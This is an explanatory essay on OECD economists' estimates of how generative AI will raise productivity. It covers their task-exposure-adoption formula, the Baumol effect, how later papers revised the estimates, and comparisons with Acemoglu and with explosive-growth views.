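The calculation in *Miracle or Myth?* begins with how much AI helps a person do a single task. Filippucci, Gal and Schief assume a gain of 30%, roughly the average of the most precise estimates from the experiments that Filippucci had reviewed with Nicoletti and others.

Next comes exposure, the share of a sector's tasks that AI could help with. They take it from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated whether the language models of 2023 could make each task at least 50% faster. A broader version adds tasks that would need extra software built on top of those models. The last factor is adoption, the share of firms that will use AI regularly in their core business ten years from now. Electricity had reached about 23% of American firms ten years after a user-friendly version appeared, and computers and the internet about 40%, so these are the low and high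 assumptions. Then

sector's productivity gain = gain per task × exposure × adoption

In finance, about half of all tasks are exposed to the models of 2023, and about 80% if the extra software is included. With low adoption and the narrower measure, productivity in finance rises by 3.5% (0.30 × 0.50 × 0.23). With high adoption and the broader measure, it rises by 9.6% (0.30 × 0.80 × 0.40). In farming, where only about a tenth of tasks are exposed on the narrower measure, productivity rises by 0.7% with low adoption. All these gains are totals over ten years.

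In *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimate gains as high as 15–20% for finance, computing and professional services. Under the formula, a sector with 80% exposure would need an adoption rate above 60% to gain even 15%, so the highest figures probably come from their scenario of uneven adoption, in which the sectors that already use AI most also adopt it fastest.

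They use a model developed by David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi to estimate the productivity gain for the whole economy from the gains in each sector. The model adds up the sectors' gains, with more weight on larger sectors, and then makes two adjustments. One raises the total because sectors buy from one another, so when banks become more productive, carmakers pay less for banking. The other lowers the total if the Baumol effect sets in.

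In the United States, the estimated boost of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity (TFP) would leave TFP about 2.5% to 6.2% higher after ten years than it would have been without AI. Labour productivity would be about 4% to 9% higher.

### The Baumol effect

Suppose people split their spending equally between two sectors, and AI doubles productivity in one of them. If they kept splitting it equally, total output would rise by 41%. But they may not want much more of what the improved sector makes. Few people, for example, would buy twice as many legal services because lawyers had become cheaper. In that case, the sector's prices fall by more than its output rises, and its share of the economy shrinks.

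How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the relative quantities people buy change when relative prices change by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.5, total output in the example rises by 37% instead of 41%, as long as workers can move to the other sector. If they can't move, output rises by only 33%.

The comparison between those last two figures may be surprising, since growth in the April 2024 paper's example slowed as workers moved into the slower sector. The *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”* proves that in a competitive economy, keeping those workers where they were would reduce growth further. They would add to a glut in the improved sector, where prices would have to fall even further before anyone bought the extra output, whereas workers who leave make things that people want more. Filippucci, Gal and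 Schief therefore recommend retraining and well-functioning capital markets rather than measures to hold workers in fast-growing industries.

The Baumol effect can be strong in a single industry. In American computer and electronics manufacturing, TFP rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007 while the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%, according to slides by Filippucci and colleagues. But for AI the effect is large only under rather extreme assumptions. In one scenario, the gain per task is 100% in the few most exposed sectors and 14% everywhere else, demand responds little to prices, and labour and capital can't move between sectors. The Baumol effect then reduces the total gain by a third. In another scenario, robots extend AI to physical tasks, the gains spread more evenly, and the effect disappears.

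### How the estimates have changed

Four more papers followed, starting with the G7 paper in June 2025. Filiz Unsal of the Economics Department joined the four authors that year for a review article, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025). Muhammed Yildirim of Harvard's Growth Lab, which studies economic development, then joined Filippucci, Gal, Laengle and Schief for *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026). Filippucci, Gal and Schief also published a short journal article in 2026, with estimates for 65 American industries.

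The papers don't all measure the same thing:

| Paper | What grows faster | Where | Extra growth a year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Miracle or Myth?*, November 2024 | TFP | United States | 0.25–0.6 |
| G7 paper, June 2025 | Labour productivity | United States and Britain | 0.4–1.3 |
| Review article, 2025 | TFP | United States | 0.3–0.7 |
| *AI Meets Trade*, March 2026 | Real income per person | OECD and G20 countries | 0.1–0.95 |
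| Journal article, 2026 | TFP | United States | up to 0.9 |

The top estimate for American TFP growth has risen from 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, probably mainly because of faster assumed adoption. The assumed gain per task has stayed at 30%. The G7 paper added a scenario in which AI spreads as quickly as mobile phones did, so that about 60% of American firms use it in their core business by 2034. Because the formula multiplies its three factors, raising adoption from 40% to 60% is enough to raise the estimate from 0.6 to 0.9. The journal article's maximum of 0.9 points is also consistent with the G7 paper's maximum. Multiplying it by 1.5 to allow for extra investment gives 1.35 points of labour productivity growth, close to the 1.3 in the table.

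In the review article, Filippucci and colleagues estimate that the gains from AI in other G7 countries will be up to 50% smaller than in the United States. This is partly because of what these countries produce. The five sectors most exposed to AI make up about a quarter of the American economy, but only about 15% of the economies of Japan, Italy and Germany. Adoption also differs. They expect 30% to 60% of firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany to use AI by 2034, compared with 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan.

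The range in *AI Meets Trade*, unlike the others, runs from the country that gains least to the one that gains most under a single scenario of medium adoption. On average, the gains are about 40% smaller with slow adoption and about 50% larger with fast adoption. The paper's estimates also include only the gains from future increases in adoption, whereas the earlier papers' estimates included the gains from all adoption expected by the end of the decade, including adoption that had already happened.

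### Gains from other countries' AI

The authors switched to real income per person because, unlike productivity, it also reflects how AI abroad affects a country through trade. AI abroad makes the country's imports cheaper but can make its exports less competitive, as in *AI and the Global Productivity Divide*.

Filippucci and colleagues estimate both effects with a model that links 76 economies. Foreign productivity accounts for up to half of the total gain in the OECD's Latin American and central and eastern European members. Firms may also learn to use AI from their foreign suppliers. If they learn a lot this way, the productivity gains triple in some Latin American countries and grow by 30% to 40% in several central and eastern European ones. The additional gain is small for most other countries, even though the authors assume stronger learning than earlier research on innovation found.

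The paper's weakest figures are for India and China. No comparable official survey covers them, so Filippucci, Gal and Schief predicted adoption from factors such as digital infrastructure and skills. For India this gave 0.04% of firms. Several less formal surveys put adoption in both countries about 50% above the American level, which would mean 9.3%, more than 200 times the prediction for India. They calculate results for both cases but mostly discuss the higher one. They recommend that statistical agencies ask firms the same questions about AI in every country.

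Differences in AI adoption explain more of the gap between countries than differences in what those countries produce, and adoption is easier for governments to change. Filippucci, Gal and Schief recommend investment in skills, data centres and reliable energy, and low barriers to trade in digital services. They also think open-source models could help countries without access to the best AI.

### Why Acemoglu expects much less

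Daron Acemoglu, whose method they adapted, expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to US TFP growth. Acemoglu (2024) wrote that neither economic theory nor the data support the most optimistic forecasts, and contrasted them with more grounded ones, such as Goldman Sachs's prediction that generative AI would raise global GDP by 7% in a decade.

Acemoglu's calculation has almost the same structure as theirs. He takes 19.9% of tasks as exposed to AI, 23% of those as worth handing to it within ten years, and an average gain of 27% per task. Multiplying these by 57%, labour's share of the cost of those tasks, gives a productivity gain of 0.7% over the decade. Filippucci, Gal and Schief use the same 23% in their low scenario and nearly the same gain per task, so neither figure explains why their lowest estimate is more than three times his.

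About half of the gap between their estimate and Acemoglu's comes from how they treat labour's share of costs. Acemoglu assumes that when AI saves time, it saves only wages. Filippucci, Gal and Schief argue that it saves capital too, because a programmer who finishes sooner also uses a computer and an office for less time. They therefore don't multiply the savings by labour's 57% share of costs, which makes their estimate about 1.75 times as high. Their argument is convincing for office work, where most tasks exposed to AI are, but less so where a machine sets the pace and a faster worker would have to wait for it. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from their higher figures for exposure to AI and from the savings that sectors pass on to one another.

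They also believe 30% is, if anything, too low. Several experiments measured time saved, and earlier papers treated a 40% cut in time as a 40% gain in productivity. But someone who needs 40% less time per task can do 67% more tasks in an hour (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67). The appendix converts all seven experiments to output per hour and finds an average gain of over 50%, which is still 41% without the three coding studies.

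*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) shows how much depends on this number. It uses Acemoglu's formula but assumes that models will keep improving, so the average gain per task over the decade is 175% instead of 27%. Productivity then rises by about 20% in ten years, but this calculation leaves out adoption. Including Acemoglu's 23% for adoption reduces the gain to about 4.6%, which is within the OECD economists' range for TFP.

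### Why others expect far more

The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek consider what would happen if AI matched people at every cognitive task. Normally, the number of workers and researchers rises slowly, which limits growth. If computers could do this work, an economy could expand its workforce by building more computers, and AI could invent better ones. Growth could then keep accelerating. Filippucci and his colleagues' formula can't produce this result, because it gives each existing task a single gain and has no term for new inventions. They acknowledge in their slides that long-run growth depends critically on whether AI speeds up innovation.

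*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode if automation advances fast enough, even if some steps in research, such as slow physical experiments, are hard to automate and hold back the rest. Such bottlenecks are a common objection, and are the Baumol effect applied to ideas.

In *AI Meets Trade*, Filippucci and colleagues reply in a footnote that AI was still far from matching human abilities, citing a 2025 OECD assessment. This was a reasonable basis for leaving human-level AI out of a central estimate, but AI has become much more capable since that assessment, and a projection to the mid-2030s needs an argument about future AI as well as current AI. The estimates are better read as the effect of spreading roughly the AI of 2023, plus some extra software, through the economy. Korinek was one of four discussants when the OECD economists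 presented their work in Philadelphia in January 2026, according to the American Economic Association's *AI and Productivity* (2026).

### The assumptions and the evidence in 2026

Adoption has so far been closest to their fast scenario. In official surveys, the share of firms using AI grew by about 50% between 2024 and 2025 in both the European Union and the United States. If adoption continues along a typical S-shaped curve, in which a technology spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, the share will reach about 60% in ten years.

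Filippucci, Gal and Schief nevertheless keep medium adoption as their central case, because many firms that use AI have not built their business around it. In 2024 about 14% of European firms used AI at all, but only 3% used it to produce their goods or services. In the United States the figures were 9% and 4%. Bringing AI into production takes new data, skills and ways of working. This is a fair reason for caution, but it means the central estimate depends on a judgement that adoption will slow from its recent pace.

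The evidence on the gain per task is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts typical gains at 20% to 60% in controlled studies but 15% to 30% in most workplace experiments, so the OECD figure of 30% is at the top of the more realistic range. But the experiments behind that figure tested tools from 2020 to 2023, and the exposure ratings are based on 2023 models. Better AI should raise both the gain per task and exposure. If workplace gains averaged 22%, the estimates would fall by about a quarter, but an equally plausible rise in exposure could offset this.

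Some economists already see an effect in national statistics. Bontadini and colleagues attribute half of the growth in American labour productivity from 2017 to 2024 to software and software research. This is weak evidence about generative AI, because it includes much software that isn't AI and most of the period came before ChatGPT. Their central forecast is that AI will add up to 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. These figures are close to the OECD estimates, though they used a different method. Imas (2026) changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the aggregate data, which he believes shows signs of gains from AI (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*).

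Other results are less encouraging. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites Danish administrative records showing that chatbots had little effect on workers' earnings or hours. Productivity could still have risen, since people may do more in the same hours for the same pay. A study of American factories by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, presented at the same American Economic Association session, found that AI lowered productivity at first and raised it only later. Filippucci and his co-authors expect a similar delay but don't model it. An average gain of 0.6 points a year could therefore mean very little for several years and much more towards the end of the decade.

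### Use by the OECD's leaders

On 20 February 2026 the OECD's Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, told a summit in India that with strong adoption AI could raise labour productivity by "up to one percentage point every year across OECD and G20 countries", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026). He didn't name a source, but the figure matches *AI Meets Trade*, published the following month, which estimates labour productivity gains ranging from 0.1 point in some countries to 1 point in those that gain most. His audience could easily have thought that every country might gain a full point.
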